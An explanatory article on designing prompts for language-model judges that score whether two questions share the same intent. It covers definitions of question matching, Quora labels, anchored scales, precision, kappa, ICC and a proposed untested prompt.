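# Using a language model to score whether two questions have the same intent: anchored scales, the lower-score rule and reliability

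## What it means for two questions to ask the same thing

Question matching is the task of deciding whether two questions seek the same thing. A recent method is to give both questions to a judge model, which is a language model instructed to score or classify text. The judge model returns either a verdict (same or different) or a number for how close the two questions are. It should compare question intent, which is what the asker wants to find out or get done, rather than wording.

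Such judges have several uses. Researchers can compare the questions that different models ask. *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to question a stronger one about maths and coding problems, and used a five-score judge to find that the trained model's early questions resembled ones the untrained model reached only some turns later. Developers of systems that predict a user's next question can compare each prediction with the one the user asked. Test designers can check that a paraphrased question still asks for the same thing. Builders of training data can remove duplicates, as *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) did to keep machine-written questions from repeating the examples in the prompt. A service that stores its answers can reuse one when a new question matches an old one.

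### Wording, topic, meaning and intent

Two questions can be alike in wording, topic or meaning without being alike in all three. "Which is the best phone to buy under 2000?" has nearly the same wording as the same question with a limit of 15,000, but the two askers want different phones. "What is GDP?" and "What is the significance of GDP?" share a topic, but a definition of GDP does not explain why it matters. "How old are you?" and "What is your age?" have the same meaning but hardly a word in common.

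Two questions can have the same intent even when they differ in meaning. *Near-duplicate Question Detection* (Dammu and Alonso, 2024), a paper from Amazon, pairs "Is the battery on the iPhone 14 decent?" with "Does the iPhone 14 last long enough on a single charge?" The questions aren't paraphrases, and the second doesn't mention a battery, but someone who asks either one most likely wants the same information.

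### Why word counts and embeddings fall short

Older software scores how similar two questions are from the words they contain. Jaccard similarity, one of the simplest measures, divides the number of words the questions share by the number of distinct words in both: J = |Q1 ∩ Q2| / |Q1 ∪ Q2|. Programmers usually delete stop words first, which are common words that carry little content in ordinary prose. Dammu and Alonso give the example of "Why should I upgrade to iPhone 14?" and "When should I upgrade to iPhone 14?", where one asker wants reasons and the other wants a date. Deleting stop words removes "why" and "when" and leaves identical words, so the pair scores 1.0, the maximum. Keeping every word would only lower the score to 0.75, because the questions share six of their eight distinct words.

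Embeddings do little better on this pair. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With SBERT, a sentence-embedding model, Dammu and Alonso got 0.968 for the why/when pair. The two battery questions, which do share an intent, got only 0.74 (and 0.25 by word overlap). Any threshold low enough to accept the battery pair therefore also accepts the why/when pair.

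Two hand-picked pairs show only that the failure happens, and newer embedding models may separate these two. The evidence on word overlap is broader. Agirre, Banea and colleagues (2016) ran a contest, *SemEval-2016 Task 1*, in which software scored the similarity of short texts, and they correlated its scores with people's (1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, 0 is none). Their baseline, which looked only at which words the two texts contained, correlated with people's scores at 0.826 on machine translations paired with corrected versions, but at 0.038 on 209 pairs of questions. The best entrant on the question pairs reached 0.747 and the median entrant 0.577, so people's scores did follow a pattern that software could detect, but word overlap did not capture it.

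Dammu and Alonso use a language model as a simple judge. They first prompt it to label a pair of questions "similar" or "not similar" and give its reasons, then use a second prompt to extract the label from the reply. On one test set of question pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora, the model's labels matched the site's 84.9% of the time, compared with 69.5% for Jaccard similarity. On another set, the model reached 84.4%, while the best system trained on Quora's pairs reached 90.5%. Such training teaches a system to predict Quora's labels, which may or may not reflect whether two questions have the same intent.

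### Two definitions, and where they part

Anyone who instructs a judge model must first decide what counts as the same question. Under one definition, based on answer substitution, two questions match if a full answer to either also answers the other. If Ans(Q) is the set of correct and complete answers to Q, the questions match when Ans(Q1) = Ans(Q2). *Combining word embeddings and convolutional neural networks to detect duplicated questions* (2020) adopts a definition of this sort for Quora's pairs. This definition is appealing because it gives the judge a practical test, which is to check whether an answer to the first question also works for the second.

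The medical question-answering literature uses a one-way version called question entailment. In *A question-entailment approach to question answering*, Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019) say that question A entails question B if any answer to B also answers A, wholly or in part. They chose the one-way form because patients write long, personal messages, while health institutes publish answers to short, general questions, and the task is to find a published question whose answer also fits the patient's message. For example, a 75-year-old who has had ringing in the ears since the mid-fifties asks for the latest news on the condition. That message entails "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?", because any answer to the short question completely answers the long one. In another example, someone whose mother has Alzheimer's asks how to begin helping with her care and what financial options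 exist for people on fixed incomes. That message still entails a standard question about resources for Alzheimer's caregivers, even though an answer to that question would cover only part of what the person asked.

Direction matters here. A request for cold medications for a 30-year-old woman entails the plain request for cold medications, on Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman's account, because general answers are relevant to her. The reverse is much less safe: advice fitted to her may be wrong for a child. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical tasks for language models, keeps the direction in its instructions. *BRIDGE* has the model return true or false for whether the answer to Question B also answers Question A, "either exactly or partially". If the two questions change places, the correct verdict can change with them, whereas two questions with the same intent have the same intent in either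 order. (Logicians use the word the opposite way: in *Questions and dependency in intuitionistic logic* (2017), one question entails another when settling the first settles the second.)

The other definition is based on the asker's goal. Dammu and Alonso count two questions as near-duplicates if they have similar intent and seek similar information about the same entity. They deliberately leave answers out of the definition because different questions can have the same correct answer. For example, "No, it does not" can correctly answer both "Does this watch need batteries?" and "Does this bike need an external lock?" This objection is strongest against terse answers, since a full one ("No, the watch is solar-powered") would not answer the question about the bike. *Unsupervised Question Duplicate and Related Questions Detection in e-learning platforms* (2023) handles the problem differently,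 by requiring both that the correct answers be equivalent and that the questions be semantically related.

The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. In one of the transcripts from Ambati and colleagues, a student model working on a problem about a bouquet asks its tutor to confirm that three dozen roses means 36. Suppose another student asks how many roses there were at the start. Both students need the same number for the same step of the solution, but "Yes" answers only the first question.

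Whether two questions ask the same thing can also depend on facts about the world. Dammu and Alonso compare the question about the iPhone 14's battery with "How good is the battery on the best-selling smartphone?" The answers are the same only while the iPhone 14 is the best-selling phone, which neither question states and which can change with sales. Even then, the askers' goals may differ, since the second asker might not care which phone it is.

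Defining intent as the asker's goal also requires deciding how broadly to define that goal. A cook and a physics student may both ask for the boiling point of water for different purposes, but they seek the same information. Comparing their purposes would wrongly separate the two questions. In Ambati and colleagues' comparison, it would instead match every pair, because every question serves the same purpose of solving the problem at hand. They therefore had their judge compare the quantity or sub-step that each question sought. A usable definition of intent must be specific enough to distinguish questions that seek different information, but general enough to ignore why a person wants it.

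The right definition depends on the use. For reusing stored answers, substitution is the right test, and it only has to work one way, because the stored answer has to serve the new question. For comparing what two models were trying to find out, the definition based on goals fits better, since the answers are incidental.

### What Quora's labels and the similarity scale measure

Much of the available data on question pairs comes from Quora, which released over 400,000 pairs, each labeled as duplicate or not. Quora's announcement, reproduced in Kaggle's *First Quora Dataset Release*, bases the labels on the principle that each "logically distinct question" should have a single page on the site. Under this goal definition, a query for the most populous state in the USA and a query for the state with the most people should share a page because their intent is identical. Quora's first sample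 contained far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added negative examples. Some were "related questions", which share a topic but ask different things, so a judge that only detects topics should do badly on them.

Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, presents Quora's labels as recording whether two questions "have the same meaning", while the software company Explosion wrote that they show whether the questions "request the same information". Some of the labels fit neither description well. In Hugging Face's copy, a question about whether Trump would pardon Edward Snowden if elected is labelled a "duplicate" of a question about Trump's take on Snowden. Two questions about the best technology recruiters in and around San Diego look closer to each other than that, but they are labelled "not duplicate". Dammu and Alonso note significant mislabelling in the dataset, and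 Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues found in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) that people shown such pairs can disagree sharply. A gap of a point or two between systems on Quora's labels is therefore weak evidence about which one better detects intent.

Other sites can use a different rule from Quora's. According to a post on Codidact, another question-and-answer site, different questions with exactly the same answer count as duplicates there, while very similar questions may not. Answer substitution makes sense there because the aim is to gather the answers in one place.

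Semantic textual similarity, the task in Agirre and colleagues' contest, replaces the yes-or-no label with a scale from 0 to 5. Two texts score 5 if they mean the same thing, 4 if they are mostly equivalent and differ only in unimportant details, and 3 if they are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing. They score 2 if they are not equivalent but share some details, 1 if they share only a topic, and 0 if they are completely dissimilar. The organisers define sameness of meaning by how a reasonable human judge would interpret the two texts, and the relation is symmetric, unlike entailment. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), which used the same scale a year later, distinguishes similarity from relatedness with the example of "night" and "day", which are highly related but not particularly similar.

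The scale was developed for statements. Question pairs formally entered the contest only in 2016, and Agirre and colleagues had to revise the instructions to accommodate them, dropping a suggestion that annotators picture what a text describes. A larger limitation for judging intent is that every step on the scale is a degree of shared meaning. The two phone-budget questions would plausibly score a 3, equivalent except for one important detail. The two battery questions might score no higher, even though they have the same intent and the phone-budget questions do not. Whether a detail is important depends on why the reader is comparing the texts, which the scale doesn't specify. *C-STS* (2023) handles this by attaching a condition to each pair, so that annotators score similarity in a stated respect. Two sentences can get the lowest score because something is large in one and small in the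 other, whatever else they share. A judge's instructions can likewise state intent as the respect in which to compare two questions.

### Terms for measuring the judge

Reliability is how consistently a pair gets the same score when the order of the questions, the run or the judge changes. Validity is how well the score measures intent rather than something else, such as shared topic or wording. A measure can be reliable without being valid. Jaccard similarity is perfectly repeatable and ignores order, but it always gives the why/when pair the maximum score, even though the two questions have different intents.

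To measure errors, researchers usually compare a judge's verdicts with people's. Suppose both sort the same 100 pairs, with these invented counts:

| | People: same intent | People: different intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: same intent** | 30 | 10 |
| **Judge: different intent** | 20 | 40 |

The 10 pairs that only the judge labels as the same are false matches, and the 20 that only the people label as the same are missed matches. Precision is the share of the judge's matches that are real, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of real matches that the judge finds, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman cite SimQ, a system that retrieves similar health questions, with a precision of 72.2% and a recall of 78.0%. Which figure matters more depends on the use. For a service that reuses stored answers, precision matters more, because a false match gives somebody the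 wrong answer, while a missed match only means the service has to generate a new one.

In the table, the judge and the people agree on 70 pairs out of 100, but two raters who ignored the questions would also agree on some pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The judge labels 40% of pairs "same" and the people label 50% "same", so by chance both would choose "same" on 20% of pairs (0.4 × 0.5) and "different" on 30% (0.6 × 0.5), for 50% agreement in total. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, which gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agirre and colleagues used kappa to screen their annotators, discarding anyone whose kappa against the other annotators' combined scores fell below 0.20.

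Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when real matches are rare. If only 5 pairs in 100 share an intent, a judge that always answers "different" agrees with people on 95% of the pairs but has a kappa of zero.

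## Writing the judge's instructions and the anchored scale

A judge model's only instructions are in its prompt, so its designers have to state there what to compare, what to ignore and what each score means. Ambati and colleagues published the two prompts they used to compare students' questions, one for maths problems and one for coding problems. Each prompt contains an anchored scale, a rating scale in which every permitted score, or anchor, has a written description.

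### The purpose of each instruction

The judge receives a problem and two student responses, which may contain reasoning as well as a question. In the maths version, it must first identify the core mathematical question in each response. The students usually also greet the tutor, restate the problem and work through some of it, so a judge that compared whole responses would mostly be comparing two retellings of the same problem.

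The judge must score only the intent, not the wording or style. Ambati and colleagues break intent down into the quantity or relation the student seeks, the sub-step of the solution that the question advances, and the information the student needs to proceed. This keeps two questions from counting as a match just because both aim to solve the problem.

Some similarity prompts count wording. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge rates pairs of sentences on a scale with no written anchors and must consider factors including sentence structure and shared vocabulary. That may suit general ratings of similarity, but for judging whether two questions have the same intent, it would raise the score of the why/when pair about the iPhone 14 because the questions share nearly all their words.

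Ambati and colleagues allow five scores, with these meanings:

| Score | Maths prompt | Coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The intents have no connection, or conflict | The same |
| 0.25 | Both questions concern the problem, but different aspects of it | Both concern the task, but raise different concerns |
| 0.5 | The broad topic is the same, but the sub-step or target differs | The area is the same, but the sub-goal or piece of code differs |
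| 0.75 | Scope or variables differ slightly, but the route to the answer does not | Scope or programming-interface details differ slightly, but the practical goal does not |
| 1 | The questions are mathematically equivalent and differ only in phrasing or notation | The requests are equivalent and differ only in phrasing |

The fixed list stops the judge from returning a score that has no definition, such as 0.6. The top two maths anchors are the easiest to apply because the judge can check whether the questions are equivalent and whether they are solved the same way.

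The anchors at 0.25 and 0.5 are harder to tell apart. Suppose a problem describes a train journey, and one student asks how far the train travels while another asks how long it stops. The questions concern different aspects of the problem, which fits 0.25, but they share a broad topic and differ in their target, which fits 0.5. Two sensible questions about the same short problem will probably have some connection, so the judge may rarely need 0.

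When two anchors both seem to fit, the judge must choose the lower one. It must reply only in JSON, a structured format, so that other software can process the reply. The reply contains the score and a justification of at most 20 words, so that a person can see why the judge picked that anchor.

The order of those two fields is a weakness. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what precedes it. A justification that follows the score therefore can't influence the score, and may simply defend a number the model has already committed to. (The order matters less for models that reason at length before replying.)

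The coding prompt tells the judge to consider the intended question or goal, "not the surrounding explanation". The maths prompt has no such instruction. It tells the judge to disregard "surface form", but a student's reasoning is not surface form, so a judge could follow the maths prompt and still score two responses higher because they share reasoning.

### Why the progress judge may use values in between

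Ambati and colleagues also had a judge score how far each student had progressed towards a solution. In that prompt, they describe the same five points from 0 to 1, but tell the judge to use intermediate values, such as 0.62, when progress falls between them. The instructions probably differ because a student can be more than halfway to a solution without being nearly there, while it's much less clear what it would mean for two questions to have 62% of the same intent.

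A judge that is allowed to give intermediate scores may not use them. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to score the similarity of two documents from 0 to 100, where the documents were identical except for one altered sentence. Their prompt divided the scale into four described bands. In one setting, 78% of the scores from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, the edges of the bands. The newer GPT 5.6 Sol did not show this pattern, and it consistently gave near-perfect scores to the longest documents when the altered sentence was in the middle.

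### What the scores were used to show

Ambati and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as the judge. On maths problems, it compared the trained student's question at each turn with the untrained student's questions at every turn. A heatmap shows the results, with darker cells for more similar questions.

In the text, where turns are numbered from 0, the trained student's question at turn 0 resembles the untrained student's questions at turns 1 to 4, and the trained student's question at turn 1 resembles those at turns 2 to 4. Ambati and colleagues conclude that the trained student asks high-quality questions one to three turns earlier. The figure's caption numbers turns from 1 and gives the lead as two to three turns. The numbering can't explain the discrepancy, because adding one to every turn leaves the lead unchanged. The resemblances fit a lead of anywhere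 from one to four turns.

A question that resembles four later questions is hard to place in a sequence. It may be advanced, it may be so broad that it partly matches almost anything, or the untrained student's later questions may be much alike. Scoring that student's questions against one another would help to distinguish these explanations.

In the main maths experiments, only the trained student received feedback on a trial attempt before asking its first question. If the comparison of questions used the same set-up, some of the trained student's lead could come from that feedback rather than the training.

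Ambati and colleagues don't report checking the similarity scores against people's judgements, and the judge was the same model that played the tutor. Their claim that trained students ask more advanced questions earlier depends on this judge. They tested the students' answers directly, so their finding that trained students solve more problems doesn't depend on it.

### The rose problem

Ambati and colleagues illustrate the claim with the transcript about a bouquet. Susan has three dozen roses, gives half to her daughter and puts the rest in a vase. A third of those in the vase wilt overnight, and the student must work out how many are left once she removes them. (The answer is 12.)

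The untrained student first asks whether three dozen means 36. On its next turn, it works out that 18 roses went into the vase and asks how to calculate the number that wilted. The trained student begins by listing the events in the problem, then writes that it needs to calculate the initial number of roses and follow the steps. It asks the tutor whether it has understood correctly and isn't missing any information. According to Ambati and colleagues, this opening question is similar to the untrained student's second question, so the training saved a turn.

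The maths prompt's three criteria give a different picture:

| | Trained student, first question | Untrained student, first question | Untrained student, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity sought | None in particular | Roses at the start | Roses that wilted |
| Sub-step | Checking the whole plan | Converting three dozen to 36 | Taking a third of 18 |
| Information requested | Confirmation | Confirmation | A method |

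The scores in this example are the writer's own, because the transcript doesn't include the judge's. The trained student's question doesn't match the untrained student's second question on any of the three criteria, so that pair gets 0.25, the score for questions about different aspects of the same problem. The case for 0.5 is stronger when the trained student's question is compared with the untrained student's first question, since both ask the tutor to confirm something before any calculation. But a judge who is unsure whether to give 0.25 or 0.5 must choose 0.25, so this pair gets 0.25 too. The questions alone are no reason to place the trained student a turn ahead.

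Outside the question itself, the trained student's response and the later one both mention that a third of the flowers wilted and that the student must find how many remain. Those details come from the problem, so any student who restated it would include them. The trained student names finding the initial number of roses as the next step, which is where the untrained student starts. Even if the judge counted the reasoning, the case for a one-turn lead would be weak.

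One transcript can't overturn a pattern across many problems, but Ambati and colleagues chose this one to illustrate the pattern, and it shows how the judge could mistake shared reasoning for a shared question. The heatmap is for maths, and the maths prompt doesn't explicitly warn the judge against this mistake.

There is some evidence that surrounding text affects a judge's scores. Aksoy and colleagues had judges score the similarity of two documents that differed only in one altered sentence. They kept that alteration the same and changed the sentences around it. When the surrounding sentences came from an unrelated document, the similarity score rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and type of alteration, by up to 9.7 points out of 100. The study compared documents rather than questions and did not tell the judges to ignore the surrounding text, so the effect may differ in size here.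 Removing the reasoning is still safer than asking the judge to ignore it. A separate step can extract the question from each response, so that the judge compares only the questions.

### Describing the middle of the scale

In earlier work, *SciQAG*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system that writes questions and answers from scientific papers, and wanted to check whether its questions were repetitive. They found that METEOR, an older measure based on matching words, could not distinguish a question about the advantages of zeolites (a class of porous minerals) from one about their disadvantages. They therefore used a language model, Mixtral 8×7B, to score similarity of intent from 0 to 100, with descriptions only for the two ends of the scale.

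The prompt defines 0 as no shared intention and 100 as completely the same intention, but doesn't define the values in between. The model compared every pair among the ten questions written for each of 50 papers, which gave 45 pairs per paper and 2,250 scores in total. The scores were reported on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.186. About 87% were below 0.3 and 2% were above 0.7. The remaining 10% or so are hard to interpret, because two designers could reasonably disagree about what a score of 0.5 should mean.

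Wan and colleagues describe their method as chain-of-thought prompting, which usually means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Their prompt lists steps for the model to follow, such as working out what each question asks for, but it also tells the model to output only a score, without explaining it. Mixtral therefore could not write out the steps, and nobody could check afterwards whether it had misread a question.

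A scale with fewer points is easier to describe in full. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that corrects a language model's text using evidence from the web. Human raters judged whether the corrections had changed a passage's intent, using a scale with three levels and an example for each. The task here differs in that a judge model compares questions.

The example for the top level pairs two passages on how Britain's National Health Service is funded. One gives the budget as £176.5 billion and the other as £118 billion, but they count as very similar because both explain where the money comes from and how large the budget was. In effect, the raters were comparing the questions that the passages answer. Two passages about the owner of Reading football club count as only somewhat similar because they go on to give different kinds of detail.

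The example for the lowest level is the most useful one for a judge of questions. It pairs two nearly identical sentences about the two houses of India's parliament, one giving the number of elected members in the Lok Sabha and the other the number in the Rajya Sabha. A rater who scored by wording would put this pair at the top of the scale.

Gao and colleagues later reduced the three levels to two, counting a passage as preserving the original intent only if it did so completely. The middle level was still useful because raters could put doubtful cases there without counting them as successes. Their raters also considered the style of presentation, which a judge of question intent should ignore.

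### Building a score from separate checks

A prompt can have the judge answer several simpler questions instead of giving one overall impression. Burnat and Davidson (2026) do this in a codebook, a set of written instructions for raters. Their paper, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, studies whether language models behave differently when told that a request is part of a test. They wrote two versions of each of 20 requests and needed the two to be equivalent.

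The raters check whether both versions of a question have the same intent, require the same effort and expertise, would lead a model to make the same decision about whether to comply, and would release the same content. The answers determine a score from 1 to 5. For example, a pair that asks different questions about one topic gets 2, and a pair that keeps the intent but clearly shifts the difficulty, scope or specificity gets 3. If two raters disagree, they can trace the disagreement to a particular check, which is hard to do when each score comes from a single overall impression.

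The checks and the levels don't fit together perfectly, however. No level covers a pair that passes every check except the one about compliance. The guidance on scope also conflicts. One worked example pairs a question about the blood alcohol concentration at which people are typically unsafe to drive with one about which blood alcohol levels go with impaired driving. The first is about a single threshold and the second about a range. The codebook gives this pair a 4, following its instruction to deduct one level for a shift in scope, but its description of a 3 also includes a clear shift in scope. The difference between a 3 and a 4 matters because one of the planned analyses includes only pairs that score at least 4.

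Burnat and Davidson planned to have three people rate the pairs, but in their pilot they used a judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in their place. It gave 13 of the 20 pairs a 4 and the other seven a 5. We can't learn much about the judge from these scores, because none of the pairs were known to differ in intent. A judge that never gave less than a 4 would have produced much the same scores. A useful pilot would also have included pairs that clearly deserved a 1, 2 or 3.

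Another problem is that Burnat and Davidson took all eight worked examples from the 20 pairs in the pilot. Six of the eight have a target score of 5. If the judge's prompt included the examples, it contained the target scores for 8 of the 20 pairs used to test the judge. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) avoids this problem because the three worked examples its human raters read beforehand were not among the pairs of model responses they compared.

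That study also had the raters score meaning and form separately in a second round. A question judge could do the same, with one score for intent and another for wording. The analysis wouldn't use the wording score, but the judge would have somewhere to record similar wording, which shouldn't affect the intent score.

### Conditions that override the scale

Some prompts set the score to zero if a certain condition is met, whatever else is true of the pair. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant to predict a user's next reply and use that prediction to revise its own response. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, then judged how well each prediction matched a simulated user's reply. Its prompt describes scores at intervals of 0.2 from 0 to 1 and allows any value in between. The judge writes a short rationale before the score, which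 is the better order.

The prompt requires predictions in the user's voice. A prediction such as "The user will ask for clarification" gets 0, even if the user did that. The requirement makes sense because the assistant's job was to write the user's reply rather than describe it. But it means the score measures both how well the assistant anticipated the user and whether it used the right voice.

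On maths problems, the trained assistant's predictions averaged 46.6 out of 100, compared with 29.9 for a version that also made predictions during training but was never trained to match them to the user's replies. We can't tell from these averages how much of the gap came from better anticipation and how much from fewer predictions in the wrong voice. Zeng and colleagues could have distinguished the two by recording wrong-voice predictions in a separate field. A separate field would also help when a response contains no question, because a score of 0 would wrongly record that two questions had different intents.

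The designs also disagree about pairs that share only a topic, such as the two questions about GDP:

| Prompt or codebook | Permitted scores | Same topic, different request |
|---|---|---|
| Ambati and colleagues | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 or 0.5 |
| Wan and colleagues | 0 to 100 | 0 in the worked example on pros and drawbacks |
| Burnat and Davidson | 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0 to 1, with descriptions every 0.2 | 0.2 |

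An average score is therefore meaningless without the prompt that produced it. Wan and colleagues found an average of 0.186, but the same questions might have averaged noticeably higher under Ambati and colleagues' anchors.

### A prompt for general questions

The prompt below is the writer's own and is untested. It is for comparing everyday questions after an earlier step has removed any reasoning around them. It keeps five scores so that it is easier to compare with the work of Ambati and colleagues.

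| Instruction to the judge | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| You will read two questions, A and B. Rate how far the people asking them want the same thing. | The judge should compare what the askers want, not how similar the texts look. |
| Use any background only to understand the questions. Do not compare it. | A question such as "How many are left?" makes no sense without its context, but a shared context should not raise the score. |
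| If either text contains no question, or several separate ones, give no score and say why. | A zero would look like a difference in intent. Someone can split a text with several questions and resubmit it. |
| For each question, write one sentence stating what the asker wants to find out or get done. | This makes the judge settle what each question means before comparing them, and lets a person spot a misreading. |
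| Ignore wording, length, tone and the asker's reasons for wanting to know. | The cook's question about boiling water should still match the physics student's. |
| Count a difference in amount, date, place, person or product if it would change the answer. | One changed word can change the request, as with the two houses of India's parliament. |
| Do not treat two descriptions as equivalent just because they refer to the same thing today. | The best-selling smartphone may be a different phone next year. |
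| Imagine a full answer to each question, written in complete sentences. | Unrelated questions can share the answer "No", but they rarely share a full answer. |
| 1.00: A full answer to either question would satisfy both askers. | The test works in both directions, so a general question doesn't match a narrower one just because its answer covers both. |
| 0.75: The same, except for a minor detail that neither asker would be likely to miss. | Small differences need a place of their own, or the judge will have to ignore them or exaggerate them. |
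| 0.50: A full answer to one question would give the other asker a substantial part of what they want, but not all of it. | This defines the middle by how useful the answer is, which is easier to check than whether two questions are "related". |
| 0.25: The subject is the same, but a full answer to one question would leave the other largely unanswered. | A shared topic earns a little credit, but can't reach the middle of the scale. |
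| 0.00: The subjects are different. | The lowest score has a clear use, separate from that of 0.25. |
| If you are torn between two scores, give the lower one. | This suits uses where a false match does more harm than a missed one. |
| Reply in JSON with the two sentences about intent, then the main difference between them, then the score. | The score comes last, so it can depend on the comparison. |

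The prompt also needs worked examples, taken from outside the pairs that the judge will score. At least one should have similar wording but different intents, such as "How do I renew my passport?" and "How long does it take to renew my passport?", which would get 0.25. Another should have the same intent in different words, such as "How can I stop hiccupping?" and "What gets rid of hiccups?", which would get 1. A third should show the middle of the scale, such as "How do I get to the airport by train?" and "What are the ways of getting to the airport?", which would get 0.5 because the answer about trains covers only one of the ways.

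A designer can try the anchors by hand before running the judge. The questions about the best phone under 2,000 and under 15,000 get 0.25, since a recommendation for one budget would be little help with the other. The two questions about the iPhone 14's battery get 1 if "decent" refers to how long a charge lasts, and perhaps 0.75 if it could also cover how well the battery ages. The questions about blood alcohol remain difficult to score. A full answer about the levels that go with impaired driving would probably include the threshold the other asker wants, but an answer giving only the threshold would leave out the rest, and the designer can't tell from the anchors whether the missing part is minor or substantial.

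## Choosing the range and number of points on the scale

Ambati and colleagues allowed five scores, but there are other ways to record how close two questions are. With invented results, this is how the main formats would treat the two questions about getting to the airport, one of which asks only about trains:

| Format | Result for the airport pair | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | No | Errors are easy to count | The partial overlap disappears |
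| A few described scores | 0.5 | Each score has a stated meaning | Some pairs fall between two descriptions |
| A long numerical range | 55 out of 100 | Small differences can show | Nobody can say what separates 55 from 60 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.2 | The designer can choose the cut-off later | It reflects how sure the model is, not how far the questions overlap |
| Odd one out of three | Depends on the third question | The judge needn't hold to a fixed standard | No score means "same intent" |

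### Yes or no

A yes-or-no judge suits a service that reuses stored answers, since the service must either reuse an answer or generate a new one. But two judges with the same accuracy can make very different kinds of error.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models 600 very hard exam questions, each with a proposed answer and the correct one. The models had to say whether the proposed answer was right. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. Leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, varied far more. It was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. (The proposed answers came from another Gemini model, which may partly explain the first figure.)

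More detailed prompts made the judges stricter. Leniency, the share of errors that were wrong acceptances, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompts to 52.4% with the longest. Wrong acceptances fell from about 330 to 249, but wrong rejections rose from about 76 to 226, so the total number of errors rose from 406 to 475.

The task was marking answers, so the figures may not carry over to pairs of questions. The correct verdicts also depend partly on the judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed on it, so a mistake that nearly all of them shared would not be counted as a mistake. Still, anyone who lengthens a yes-or-no prompt should count false matches and missed matches separately, because accuracy alone could hide the change.

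### The probability of "yes"

A yes-or-no question can also produce a graded score. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *-PLUIE*, compare the probabilities of two tokens:

score = log( p(Yes) / p(No) )

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "No" has 0.1, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. A score above 0 counts as a yes. This method produces no written reply to interpret and takes about as much computing as writing one token.

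Lemesle and colleagues tested the method on 1,914 pairs of French sentences, made by changing one word at a time. A third of the pairs were paraphrases. In one example, changing two letters turns *boulotté* (gobbled up) into *boulonné* (fastened with bolts) in a sentence about children eating all the cakes. Older similarity measures did no better on this set than calling every pair a paraphrase. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, got 74% of the pairs right whether the researchers used its probabilities or its written answers, but using the probabilities took 3.6 minutes instead of 23.

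The other gain is an adjustable cut-off. Lowering it from 0 to −7.63 raised recall from 54% to 77% and reduced precision from 61% to 54%. Lemesle and colleagues chose that cut-off using the same pairs, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. They also tested Phi-4 on judging whether translated instructions for a computer network kept the intent of the original, and it again did equally well both ways, at 81%.

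A model's confidence in its verdict doesn't measure how much the intents of two questions overlap. A model may be certain that the two airport questions differ, and give them a strongly negative score, even though they share a good deal. It may also give a score near 0 to a pair it can't make sense of, which would look like a half match. Models can also favour one answer token whatever the question, and *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) describes this problem in tests with images. Finally, the method reads the verdict before the model has written any comparison of the two questions, so it loses the benefit of reasoning first.

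### Shorter and longer ranges

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compares the ranges 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six judge models scored the same 150 items on all three. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, included sentence pairs, toxic remarks, summaries and chatbot answers. The students used each range in a separate session, with sessions about a week or more apart, which made it harder to remember earlier scores.

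The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). They used the absolute-agreement form, which penalises a rater who always scores higher or lower than the others. For n items and k raters, the formula is:

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

MS_I reflects how much the items differ from one another, MS_R reflects how much the raters' averages differ, and MS_E reflects the variation that neither explains. Suppose people score five pairs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. MS_I is 5, MS_R is 2.5 and MS_E is 0, so the ICC is 5 / (5 + 1), or 0.83.

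For each item, the researchers compared the average of the people's scores with the average of the models' scores:

| Range | ICC, all 150 items | ICC, 25 sentence-similarity items |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.928 |

The 0–5 range did best overall, but 0–100 did best on the sentence pairs, the items closest to question matching. That lead is weak evidence because there were only 25 pairs. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval around 0.905 runs from about 0.8 to 0.96. Comparisons between ranges are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because every range was tested on the same pairs. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of range. GPT-4o's ICC with people was 0.816 over all the items on the 0–5 range, compared with 0.596 for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model.

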